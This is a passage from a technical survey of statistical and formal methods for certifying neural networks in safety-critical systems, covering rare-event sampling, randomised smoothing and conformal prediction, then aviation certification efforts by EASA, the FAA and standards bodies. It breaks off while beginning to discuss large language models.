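Multilevel splitting does not require a good q in advance. Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described the idea in 1951 for particle simulations, and Webb, Rainforth and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018).

The method needs a score that rises as the network gets closer to failing and reaches zero when it fails. For a classifier, this can be the highest output for any wrong class minus the output for the right class. The procedure then works as follows:

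1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the operational profile and compute their scores.
2. Find the level that the top tenth of the scores reach.
3. Discard the other nine-tenths and copy the survivors until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Change each copy through many small random moves, undoing any move that takes it below the level. An acceptance rule keeps the copies in proportion to the operational profile, so they spread out into a new sample of the inputs above the level.
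5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, and multiply the fractions that survived.

A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ takes nine steps of 1 in 10. If the 10,000 samples at each step are independent, the squared relative error of one step is 0.9/(0.1 × 10,000) = 0.0009. The nine squared errors add up to 0.0081, so the final relative error is about √0.0081 = 0.09, or 9 per cent.

The nine steps use only 90,000 samples, but each random move also requires running the network. With 1,000 moves per copy, as in Webb and colleagues' main experiment, the total is about 80 million runs, still less than a thousandth of 10¹¹.

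Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A prover had already settled 500 properties of this network and shown that 172 were false. Splitting found a counterexample to all 172, while plain sampling missed eight, even with ten billion samples per property. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

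### A test with a set error rate

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, turned splitting into a pass-or-fail test. Their version can work with as few as two inputs. With two, each step replaces the lower-scoring input with a copy of the other, then moves the copy at random while keeping its score at least as high as the discarded input's. Each replacement multiplies the remaining probability by roughly 0.6.

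Suppose the network's failure probability must be below 10⁻¹⁰, and the engineer accepts a 1 per cent chance of wrongly passing it. The network passes if 64 replacements produce no failure. On average, 64 replacements reach a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴, and the margin below 10⁻¹⁰ allows for random variation. With 40 random moves per replacement, the whole test takes about 2,600 runs, while the zero-failure formula would require 46 billion.

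The number of replacements grows only logarithmically as the target probability shrinks, so even extremely small targets take relatively few runs. Tit and colleagues tested whether random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel had more than a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of changing the answer of ResNet50, a widely used image network, on each of 100 ImageNet photographs. The network passed on 81 photographs, and the test took about 1,500 runs per photograph.

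However, the stated error rate is exact only if the random moves produce a truly fresh input each time. Tit and colleagues proved that the procedure approaches this ideal as the number of moves grows, but not that 20 or 40 moves are enough.

Tit and colleagues tested five properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with a threshold of 10⁻⁵⁰, and compared the results with a complete prover. The statistical test passed nine cases that the prover had rejected. They concluded that the threshold was still not low enough. But five 32-bit inputs have only about 10⁴⁸ possible combinations, so if inputs are spread fairly evenly, even one failing combination has a probability above 10⁻⁵⁰. The search may instead have missed the failures. Ten repetitions gave the same decisions, so they did not reveal the problem.

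One advantage networks have over many programs is that a ReLU network's output changes continuously with its input. The search can therefore use a score that rises as inputs get closer to causing a failure, and engineers can compute the direction in which the score rises fastest. A program that returns only "valid" or "invalid" provides no such guidance until it fails.

### How a failure region goes missing

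Importance sampling can go badly wrong when it misses a type of failure. In the sensor example, suppose the network also fails when x is −5 or less. The probability of this is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, almost 300 times that of the other failure. But a normal distribution centred on 6 produces a value below −5 only about twice in 10²⁸ runs, so the estimate stays near 10⁻⁹. The calculated error also stays small, because it depends only on the failures in the sample.

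Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that this kind of hidden underestimate can occur and demonstrated it on a problem with two variables. A simple importance sampler found only one of two important regions where failures occur. Its estimates were about 50 per cent too low, although its reported error was below 5 per cent for most settings. Splitting gave estimates that were 30 to 40 per cent too low. A factor of two would seldom change a certification decision, but the error can be much larger, as the sensor example shows.

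Splitting can miss a failure region because it keeps the inputs that look most dangerous at each step. If scores rise gradually towards one region but stay low until just before another, nearly all the inputs it keeps will be near the first. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, ran a closely related method 100 times on a function with this shape. The estimates fell into two groups, depending on whether the run had found the region that contributed most to the failure probability. The average of all 100 might have been acceptable, but an engineer who ran the method once could not tell which group the estimate belonged to.

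The remedy is to keep searching for separate regions. Given two inputs, the method computes the score at the point halfway between them. If the midpoint scores lower than both inputs, the method treats them as belonging to different regions. It then starts new searches outside the regions it has already explored. The method found all the important regions in the two introductory examples, but the midpoint test is a rule of thumb and does not guarantee that the search will find every important region.

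A search can also be good at finding failures without measuring how common they are. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the software that plans a commercial driverless truck's path when another vehicle cuts in. They added random errors to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position:

| Method | Simulations | Collisions |
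|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | 0 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 9 |

Adaptive stress testing, which trains a program to cause collisions, converged on similar patterns of errors that were far less likely than those from the diffusion method. The diffusion method found fewer collisions, but they were more varied and more realistic, and no braking could have prevented four of them. None of these percentages is a failure rate for the truck. The 2,000 plain simulations produced no collisions, which shows only that the failure rate is below about 0.15 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, under the assumed sensor errors.

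### Why a black box needs so many tests

The risk of missing a region is unavoidable if the only way to learn about a network is to run it. Suppose its possible inputs are divided into a billion cells, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹, and the network fails in one of them. A million runs can examine at most a million cells. If the failing cell is equally likely to be any of the billion, even the best choice of inputs has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing it. A method that needs only thousands of runs must therefore assume something about the failures, such as that the score rises as inputs get closer to them.

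Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, give a bound that avoids this assumption. They draw some of the inputs from the region where they expect failures and the rest from the ordinary distribution, so that no weight can exceed a known maximum W. With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability after N runs is at most

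z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where z is the importance-sampling estimate and V is the variance of the weighted results.

This bound covers failures outside the expected region, but it doesn't help with very rare ones. Even if z and V are both zero, the last term still has to fall below the target. If half of the inputs come from the ordinary distribution, W is 2, and reaching 10⁻⁹ with 95 per cent confidence takes about 17 billion runs, compared with 3 billion for the zero-failure formula. Dietrich and colleagues' method is more useful when failures are common enough to appear in the sample, because its bound then tightens faster than one from plain sampling.

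Methods that analyse the network's internals can reach rarer failures. If a prover shows that the network is correct on a set of regions whose total probability is at least 1 − 10⁻⁹, the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁹. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. It divides the inputs into safe, unsafe and undecided regions, and refines the undecided ones to narrow a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output. *BaB-prob* (2025) uses branch and bound for a similar purpose, but its main experiments required only a 95 per cent chance of a correct result. The number of cases also grows for these methods as it does for ordinary provers.

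### Extreme-value estimates

Extreme-value theory uses the largest values in samples to predict even larger ones. In 2018 Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues used it to compute the CLEVER score, which estimates how much an input must change to alter a classifier's answer.

CLEVER is a sampled version of Zakrzewski's Lipschitz calculation. It estimates the steepest slope near the input from samples instead of calculating the steepest possible slope from the weights. It measures the slope at many random nearby points, in batches, and fits an extreme-value distribution to the largest value from each batch. Dividing the margin between the top two classes by the estimated steepest slope gives the estimated distance.

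Suppose the margin is 1 and the steepest slope appears to be 1.25, so the estimated distance is 0.8. But the margin also drops by 1 within a very narrow interval at a distance of 0.2, so the true distance is a quarter of the estimate. If the interval is narrow enough, no sampled point is likely to fall inside it. Zakrzewski's calculation might give a very pessimistic answer, but it would always account for the steep interval.

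Ian Goodfellow demonstrated this weakness in a 2018 paper, which showed that CLEVER overestimates the change needed to fool a network when the network's slopes are misleadingly small at most points. Webb and colleagues add that CLEVER's supposed lower limit is often larger than a change already known to fool the network. The score may help engineers compare similar networks, but it only estimates a bound, so it cannot show that no closer counterexample exists.

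### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee about all small changes to an input, but the guarantee applies to a modified classifier, not the original network. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard version in 2019. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each copy, and returns the most common answer.

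Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel. Let p₁ be the probability of the most common class among the noisy copies, and p₂ that of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within the distance

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For two classes, with σ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.99, the two values are 2.326 and −2.326, so R is about 1.16.

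The guarantee works because the noise around two nearby images overlaps. Moving the image by a distance r reduces Φ⁻¹(p₁) by at most r/σ, whatever the network's size or structure. In the worst case, moving it by 1.16 reduces Φ⁻¹(p₁) by 2.326, which brings the top class's probability down to one half.

Nobody can calculate p₁ exactly for a large network, so engineers estimate it by sampling. If 688 noisy copies all produce the same class, then by the zero-failure formula p₁ is at least 0.99 with 99.9 per cent confidence, and the resulting certificate has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Larger distances require many more copies. Raising R to 2 with the same noise requires a p₁ of about 0.99997, and establishing that takes about 218,000 copies even if all of them agree.

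The certificate applies to the slow, noisy classifier, not to the original network, which may still change its answer after a tiny change to the image. An engineer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed version.

The distance also combines the changes to all the pixels. In a 784-pixel picture of a handwritten 7, a distance of 1.16 allows every pixel to change at once by only about 0.04, while Albarghouthi's example allowed 0.1. More noise can increase the distance but makes images harder to recognise. As with other proofs of local robustness, the certified answer may be wrong.

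### Conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction, which allows for a network's errors by returning a set of possible answers instead of a single one. In the simplest version, engineers run the trained network on labelled examples not used in training, and score each example by how badly the network's output fits the right answer.

Suppose they have 999 such examples and want the set to include the right answer 99 per cent of the time. They sort the scores and take the 990th smallest as a cut-off. For a new image, they return every class whose score is at or below the cut-off. If the new example is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every order of the 1,000 examples was equally likely, its score has the same chance of taking any of the 1,000 places, so it falls in the first 990 at least 99 per cent of the time.

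Conformal prediction needs no assumption about the network, but its guarantee is an average over all inputs. If 95 per cent of images come from daytime and 5 per cent from night-time, the prediction sets could include the right answer for every daytime image but only 80 per cent of the night-time ones, and the overall rate would still be 99 per cent. The guarantee also assumes that the data are exchangeable, and consecutive video frames or a fleet's move to a new city can break that assumption.

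The method is also ill-suited to very rare failures. A guarantee of 1 − 10⁻⁹ requires almost a billion labelled examples. With fewer, the cut-off becomes infinite and the set must include every class. Such a set always contains the correct class, but a car cannot use it to decide whether to brake, because it includes both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian".

### Generalisation bounds

Learning theory can bound a network's error rate using only its training data. Zhao and colleagues point out that if engineers count each wrong answer as one error and weight inputs by the operational profile, the error rate on new data equals the failure probability. A tight bound would therefore be a safety result that required no further testing.

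The simplest such bound extends the zero-failure formula. That formula applies to a network that does not depend on the test inputs. But training chooses a network because it fits the examples, so the bound has to hold for every network that training could have chosen. If there are H of them, the chance that any with a failure probability of e or more fits all M examples is at most H(1 − e)ᴹ. The number of examples needed to rule this out with confidence 1 − d is about

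M = (ln(1/d) + ln H)/e.

A network with n weights stored as 32-bit numbers has at most 2³²ⁿ possible settings, so ln H is about 22n. The network that could replace a five-input table has 141 weights and constants. Showing that its failure probability is below 10⁻⁹, with d = 10⁻⁹, would take about 3 trillion training examples. Showing the same bound by testing the finished network would take 20.7 billion new inputs.

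For large networks the bound is usually meaningless. If a network with a million weights correctly classifies all of its 50,000 training images, the upper limit on its error rate is 444, but no error rate can exceed 1. More refined bounds account for training favouring some networks over others. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained limits of roughly 16 to 22 per cent for digit classifiers whose measured error was about 3 per cent. This was a theoretical advance, but an ordinary test set gives a tighter limit with much less effort. European regulators have nevertheless considered such bounds as possible evidence.

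Some errors may also be unavoidable. Zhao and colleagues separate the part of the error rate that comes from ambiguous data. If one image in a thousand is so unclear that people are equally likely to give it either of two labels, no classifier can have an error rate below 1 in 2,000 when judged by those labels.

### A proposal for AI regulation

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose using statistical tests to certify systems under laws such as the EU's AI Act. They argue that these laws require developers to show that a high-risk system is safe without specifying an acceptable failure rate or a way to measure it. Their procedure divides the work:

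1. A public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the system must tolerate, such as glare or sensor noise.
2. The developer estimates the failure probability by sampling. The system passes if the upper limit is no higher than the authority's figure.

The estimate comes from *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021), a method for single inputs. It makes many randomly altered copies of an image and records, for each copy, the network's highest confidence in any wrong class. If these values are normally distributed, or can be transformed to be, the method uses the normal curve to calculate how often confidence in a wrong class would exceed a chosen threshold. An extension, gRoMA, repeats this for many images of one category, averages the results, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of the average.

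The normal curve lets the method estimate the probability of failures that never appear in the sample. Suppose the highest wrong confidence averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and an error occurs above 0.50. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so the estimated probability of an error is about 10⁻⁹, even from only 1,000 samples. But suppose one change in 10,000 triggers a different behaviour and always causes an error. A sample of 1,000 would miss it about 90 per cent of the time, and the true failure rate would be 100,000 times the estimate. A test for normality would not detect the problem in those cases, because the sample would contain none of the values that cause it.

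The evidence that the method is accurate comes from much more common failures. Levy and Perl cite a comparison in which the method's estimates for ACAS Xu networks were within 1 per cent of the exact results and took under 16 minutes to compute, compared with hours for the exact calculation. In another comparison, on typing errors in text given to a language model, the estimate was 94.44 per cent and the true value was 94.61 per cent. The difference of 0.17 percentage points is small for most purposes, but it is 1.7 million times a target of 10⁻⁹.

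Levy and Perl's main example is an automatic braking system that recognises pedestrians, with a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. They divide the permitted risk among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, and weight each by how often it occurs. They describe this as a proof of concept and report no measurements of a braking network. The example also has several unsolved problems:

- Hoeffding's inequality leads to the same formula as the Chernoff bound that Zakrzewski avoided. Limiting the error of the average to 10⁻⁹ with 99 per cent confidence would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ images, or more than 70,000 years at a million images a second.
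- The calculation starts from images that the network already classifies correctly. A detector that misses one pedestrian in a hundred on clear images could still score well.
- The target is a rate per hour, while the method estimates a probability per image, so the limit for each image may have to be far below 10⁻⁹.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bound is very conservative, that sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic group of failures, and that the guarantee does not hold if the confidence values are not normally distributed. In that case, they suggest narrowing or redefining the range of disturbances until the values fit a normal distribution, and flagging whatever remains uncertified. This keeps the mathematics valid, but the uncertified disturbances may be the ones that matter most on the road.

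This division of work also allows other kinds of evidence. An authority could set the acceptable failure rate and the operating conditions, then accept a zero-failure test, a proof or a record of use as evidence that a system stays within that rate under those conditions.

### Average inputs and chosen inputs

The table compares the methods. The last column gives the rates that each can reach if its assumption holds.

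| Method | Guarantee | Main assumption | Reachable failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Estimate of the failure probability | The tests cover every important failure region | 10⁻⁹ or lower |
| Multilevel splitting | Estimate, or a test with a set error rate | Random moves reach every important failure region | 10⁻¹⁵ or lower |
| CLEVER | None, only an estimated distance | Sampled slopes reveal the steepest one | Does not give one |
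| Randomised smoothing | The smoothed classifier's answer stays the same within a distance | Normally distributed noise and enough samples | Does not give one |
| Conformal prediction | The set includes the right answer at a chosen average rate | Exchangeable examples | About 1/n with n labelled examples |
| Generalisation bounds | Upper limit on the error rate | Training examples come from the operational profile | Often no useful limit for large networks |
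| RoMA and gRoMA | Estimated rate of errors under random changes | Normally distributed confidence values | Not demonstrated near 10⁻⁹ |

A failure rate weights each input by how often it occurs, but an attacker can choose an input that would almost never occur by chance. A picture with 784 pixels and 256 brightness levels has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible versions. If the network fails on only a billionth of them, an attacker still has about 10¹⁸⁷⁹ to choose from.

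A failure can be easy to find deliberately even when random changes almost never cause it. Suppose a simple classifier adds up the brightness of 784 pixels, counting some as positive and others as negative, and changes its answer if the total falls by 19.6. If every pixel randomly becomes 0.1 brighter or darker, most of the changes cancel out, and the total falls that far only about once in a trillion tries. An attacker who knows the signs can make every change lower the total, so changing each pixel by 0.025, a quarter of the random amount, is enough.

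Webb and colleagues accept that their method may be unsuitable when someone is trying to cause a failure, because the relevant measure is then the distance to the nearest counterexample. Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks. Robustness to random changes is still attractive because it can be much easier to achieve. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that for some problems achieving it requires no more training data than ordinary learning and reduces accuracy very little, while robustness to every possible change can require far more data.

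Randomised smoothing is an exception in the table because it covers every change within its distance, including any an attacker chooses. But an attacker can make a larger change, for instance by putting a sticker on a road sign. Nobody chooses the readings of a fuel gauge to make it fail, so an average failure rate is a reasonable measure of its safety. For a camera on a public road, the number of failures also depends on how many people try to cause them.

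## What have certification authorities accepted?

Aviation regulators have so far accepted small networks with fixed weights, in systems that advise or warn pilots. For now, the European regulator doesn't allow networks at software levels A and B, regardless of what engineers can prove about them. Part of the difficulty is that DO-178C, the industry guidance that defines those levels, relies on checks that reveal almost nothing about a trained network.

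### Why DO-178C fits badly

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's code the tests have run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also produce both outcomes of every decision, and level A adds a stricter check on the conditions within each decision.

Engineers derive the tests from the requirements, so code that the tests never reach may not correspond to any requirement. Suppose a fuel-pumping program contains a branch that closes a valve in cold weather, and no requirement mentions it. The tests would probably miss that branch. The engineers would see that it was untested and either delete it or write the missing requirement.

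The code that runs a ReLU network is a few nested loops that multiply, add and replace negative sums with zero. Apart from when to end each loop, its only decision is whether a sum is negative. The fuel gauge's code reaches that decision 108 times per reading, and some sums will almost certainly be negative and others positive, so one test covers every statement and every decision. The same would almost certainly be true if all the weights were random.

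Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that a single test can give 100 per cent coverage. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, writes that coverage cannot detect unintended behaviour in a network or gaps in its training data.

DO-178C also expects engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and back again, so that a reviewer can check why a particular line is there. In a network, every line of code helps compute the same formula, and the behaviour specific to the task comes from the weights. Nobody can trace any one of the fuel gauge's 3,300 weights and constants to a particular requirement.

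Nabney and colleagues saw short, generic code as one of the advantages of networks. This makes the code easy to check, but it also means that coverage and traceability provide almost no evidence about the application.

A look-up table has a similar problem, because testing its interpolation code reveals little about its entries. But someone can check each entry against its correct value, and a single network weight has no such value. In this respect a network is harder to certify than the table it replaces, contrary to Zakrzewski's argument. Zakrzewski's method compares the network's outputs with the table's, so a regulator has to accept a proof in place of the usual evidence.

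The poor fit matters less at level D, where, according to Cofer, engineers mainly test whether software meets its requirements and provide very little evidence about how it works inside.

### What became of the early claims

Hull and colleagues reported in 2002 that the FAA was qualifying their tool for checking flight-control networks. Qualifying a tool means accepting that engineers can rely on its results without repeating the check another way. Qualifying this tool would not have meant approving any particular network. It is unclear whether the FAA completed the process.

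If it did, the tool did not open a general route to certification. *AFE 87 Final Report* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) described a study by aircraft and avionics makers, NASA and the FAA that found an extensive literature on machine learning but little research on assuring its safety. The study concluded that machine learning needed new methods of assurance, partly because nobody specifies a network's behaviour explicitly. *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II*, a talk given while the industry was drafting a new standard, noted that there was still no recognised way to certify such systems, even at low criticality.

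Redman and colleagues did accept one premise of the early argument, as they expected the first networks in commercial aviation to stop learning before they entered service. They also suggested pairing a network with a monitor that detects unacceptable outputs and intervenes. Such a monitor can keep the aircraft safe without a proof about the network, but only if it recognises a bad output in time.

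### Learning assurance in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a process called learning assurance, which extends the usual planned search for mistakes to a neural network's data and training. The applicant has to show that the network performs as required, handles inputs that were not in its training data, and tolerates disturbances.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for preparing the data, training the network and checking the result, which makes a W. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe several of its objectives:

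| Objective | What the applicant has to do |
|---|---|
| DM-07 and DM-08 | Define the quality the data must have, and check that the data have it |
| LM-02 and LM-05 | Choose performance measures, and test the network against them on independent data that reflect its use |
| LM-03 | Identify the training tools, and qualify them if the safety argument relies on them |
| LM-04 | Give numerical bounds on how well the network generalises to new data |
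| LM-06 | Show that converting the trained network for use on the aircraft does not degrade its behaviour |

LM-04 is hard to meet by theory alone because generalisation bounds for large networks are usually too loose to be useful, so applicants typically combine theoretical analysis with extensive testing on varied and difficult data. EASA managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find concrete ways of meeting the learning-assurance objectives.

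Formal proof is one possible source of evidence. In a 2023 project with EASA, the avionics maker Collins Aerospace matched formal methods to the agency's objectives. It used the example of a network that estimates how long a component will last. The same network appears in VNN-COMP. Cofer, who works at Collins, reports that engineers checked the data with statistics and also checked the network's stability, robustness and monotonicity.

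Such checks can find the unintended behaviour that coverage misses. Cofer describes an analysis that used the prover Marabou to check a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But it also showed that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

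Christensen and colleagues argue that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite set of tests can establish correctness across a large input space. The zero-failure formula does not resolve this objection, because EASA also wants evidence of stable behaviour across the intended operating conditions, including unusual ones.

EASA's initial limits apply no matter how strong this evidence is. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency will at first accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and none at level A or B. Even a Safety Net that matches its table at every grid point would be excluded if its function required level A or B. An applicant also cannot lower a network's level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

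### European guidance and proposed rules

Separately from the software levels, EASA classifies AI by how much it leaves to people. EASA (2026) describes four AI levels:

- **Level 0** processes information without direct contact with a user or any link to a decision.
- **Level 1** helps people gather information, analyse it or decide.
- **Level 2** makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight.
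- **Level 3** works with little or no human intervention.

EASA publishes its guidance in a series of concept papers. The second issue, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. A proposed third issue, published on 3 June 2026, adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA (2026) invited comments on the proposal until 12 August.

The agency has also begun writing rules. Its first proposal, published on 10 November 2025, sets out general requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents it as a response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the requirements to individual areas of aviation. In the meantime, EASA can use the concept papers to set special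 conditions for particular projects.

### The American approach

The FAA has started with individual applications instead of general rules. An applicant proposes a way to show that its system is safe, and the applicant and the FAA record what they agree on in an issue paper. The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The first approvals are to cover only learned AI, preferably in less critical functions.

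In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six things it wants to know about a trained network:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones in the data
- how it behaves inside and outside its intended operating conditions
- the error to expect when it is in use
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much the output changes when an input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

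Two of these are close to the methods of the 1990s. Nabney and colleagues wanted assessors to measure expected error, and Zakrzewski's Lipschitz constant limits sensitivity to small changes.

Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that the FAA is concerned about a draft industry standard that emphasises the development process over the deployed network. This concern fits Zakrzewski's point that a trained network is a fixed function, however it was trained. The FAA still wants evidence about the data, because in most applications the data define what the network should do.

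In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (2024), NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues advised the FAA on what evidence to ask for. They focused on fixed feedforward networks and included formal methods among the evidence, along with checks on the requirements, data, performance and final implementation. They did not say how much evidence an applicant would need at each level of criticality.

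### A joint standard, still in draft

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to fill the gap in DO-178C and related guidance. The resulting standard has two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. Radoslaw Zakrzewski of Simmonds Precision Products, the company behind the fuel-gauge patent, is the committee's secretary.

The seventh draft of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only networks that learn offline from labelled examples, and only up to level C. It adds a process for the data and the network but leaves the existing standards for ordinary software and hardware in place.

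The draft treats a deployed network as software that is either correct or incorrect. It also treats safety in machine learning as a matter of performance, with thresholds and accepted errors. These positions are compatible if the requirement permits some errors. For example, if a runway-sign reader may misread up to 2 per cent of signs, a network that misreads 1 per cent meets its requirement. The safety assessment then has to show that the rest of the aircraft can tolerate those errors.

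The committee had planned to publish in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments on an earlier draft. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft in late October, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027. A second edition will cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

### Approvals and demonstrations

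The known cases differ in both criticality and how far they have got:

| System | What it does | Software level | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embraer runway-overrun alert | Warns pilots during landing | Not announced | Approved in Brazil in 2025 |
| Collins cruise-level adviser | Suggests an efficient altitude | D | FAA agreed how to show compliance |
| Daedalean traffic detection | Finds other aircraft in camera images | C | No certificate announced by early December 2026 |
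| Runway-sign reader | Detects and identifies airport signs | Up to C | Research demonstration |

The clearest example of an approval is Embraer's system, which warns pilots if the aircraft may be unable to stop on the runway but cannot act on the controls. Brazil's civil aviation agency, ANAC, announced the approval on 29 December 2025, together with a special condition for AI in aircraft. The system uses small feedforward networks with frozen weights because they calculate quickly and need little memory. Zakrzewski gave similar reasons for replacing tables. ANAC did not announce the software level or the evidence that Embraer supplied, so the announcement does not show whether the approval relied on a proof.

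The Collins network suggests cruising altitudes and replaces a slower algorithm, so engineers could compare it with a conventional calculation. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper setting out how such evidence could satisfy its requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, say this shows that existing processes can certify machine learning. But an agreed method is weaker evidence for this than a certified product would be, and the most awkward parts of DO-178C do not apply at level D.

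Daedalean's traffic detector is a harder test because nobody can write a complete specification for recognising an aircraft in an image. AIN (2025) reported in June that the Swiss company was seeking approval from both EASA and the FAA at level C. The regulators had completed two of four planned audits, and the company expected certification by the end of the year. AOPA, the US pilots' association, described certification as still under way that October.

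CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager expected an unnamed traffic-detection system to be certified, possibly in early 2026. Neither regulator appears to have announced a certificate for Daedalean's system by early December. The defence company Destinus bought Daedalean in January 2026, and Aerospace Testing International reported that civil development would continue.

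Without a certificate, there is no public account of what evidence regulators would find sufficient. Earlier research gives some idea of what they might consider. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* examines visual traffic detection, including ways to flag images unlike the training data and to combine the network with conventional tracking software. Tracking can compensate for a single missed detection but not for a long run of them.

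Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel used the runway-sign reader to explore how far existing standards could apply to neural networks. The related NASA talk describes a workflow intended to meet all the current objectives at levels D and C. Christensen and colleagues accept that such projects have shown compatibility up to level C, but consider the standard methods insufficient above that level. Even at level C, meeting the objectives proves less about a network than about a conventional program, because a single test can satisfy the statement-coverage objective for a network.

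Each of the four systems either leaves the decision to the pilot or is still at the research stage. Their progress is therefore weak evidence of whether a network would be easier to certify than a conventional program when one wrong output could destroy the aircraft.

### Standards and practice outside aviation

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers formal methods for neural networks in any industry. It treats proof and statistics as complementary. Statistical analysis can demonstrate that a network keeps performing under varying conditions, but only formal analysis can prove it.

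The standard also states that local robustness has limits, and that properties covering all inputs are easier to define when each input has a clear meaning, as in collision avoidance.

US carmakers have long certified their own vehicles against federal safety standards, without federal approval of each design. Some states also require permits for driverless cars. Much of the public evidence about the safety of driverless cars comes from their use on the road, such as Waymo's crash record. Aviation cannot rely on evidence from use for its most critical functions, because their allowed failure rates are too low to check by flying.

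### Which premises regulators accept

Regulators have adopted some premises of the simplicity argument as conditions for considering a network at all, but not as reasons to ask for less evidence:

| Premise | Regulators' position |
|---|---|
| Weights are fixed after training | Accepted, and a condition for the first approvals |
| The network has no loops | No general requirement, though NASA's advice and the Brazilian approval concern feedforward networks |
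| The code is small and generic | Existing software standards still cover the code, but applicants need further evidence about the data and weights |
| A reference function exists | Helpful but not required; data can define the intended behaviour |
| There are few inputs | Not enough to lift the limits on criticality |
| The safety target is a probability | Performance statistics count as evidence, but do not replace the other objectives |

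Cofer has proposed that regulators consider neural networks even at level A if they have only a few numerical inputs with known ranges. Applicants would still have to follow the full learning-assurance process. They would also have to justify the absence of unintended behaviour by formal proof, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. Cofer's examples of simple applications include fuel measurement and ACAS Xu. Networks that interpret images would not qualify.

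This resembles Zakrzewski's original case for certification but adds requirements for the data and training. Neither EASA's initial policy nor the draft joint standard makes such an exception.

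## Does the argument extend to large language models?

Most of the argument does not extend to large language models. These are transformer networks that generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their weights are fixed in use, but they accept almost any text, produce answers in a loop and have no reference function to match. Proofs about them cover either tiny models or single prompts, so most of the evidence about their safety is statistical.

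### The premises one by one

Fixed weights no longer guarantee that the same input gives the same output, because a large language model computes a probability for every possible next token and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Unless the software always picks the most likely token, a property therefore has to concern the probability of an answer. Other things besides the weights also have to stay the same. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives statistical guarantees that hold only while the weights, the method of choosing tokens, the developer's standing instructions and the mix of prompts are unchanged.

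A large language model computes a single prediction without loops, but it needs a loop to generate text. Limiting the length of the answer makes the loop finite but does not make it easy to check, because a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens allows about 7 × 10⁴⁶ possible sequences of ten tokens.

Engineers need an invariant to verify such a loop. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found one for a network that computes shortest paths by repeating one update. They checked the update once and used induction to prove that, given enough passes, the network computes the correct distance on a graph of any size, as long as that distance is at most 4,096. Nobody knows a comparable invariant for a conversation with a large language model.

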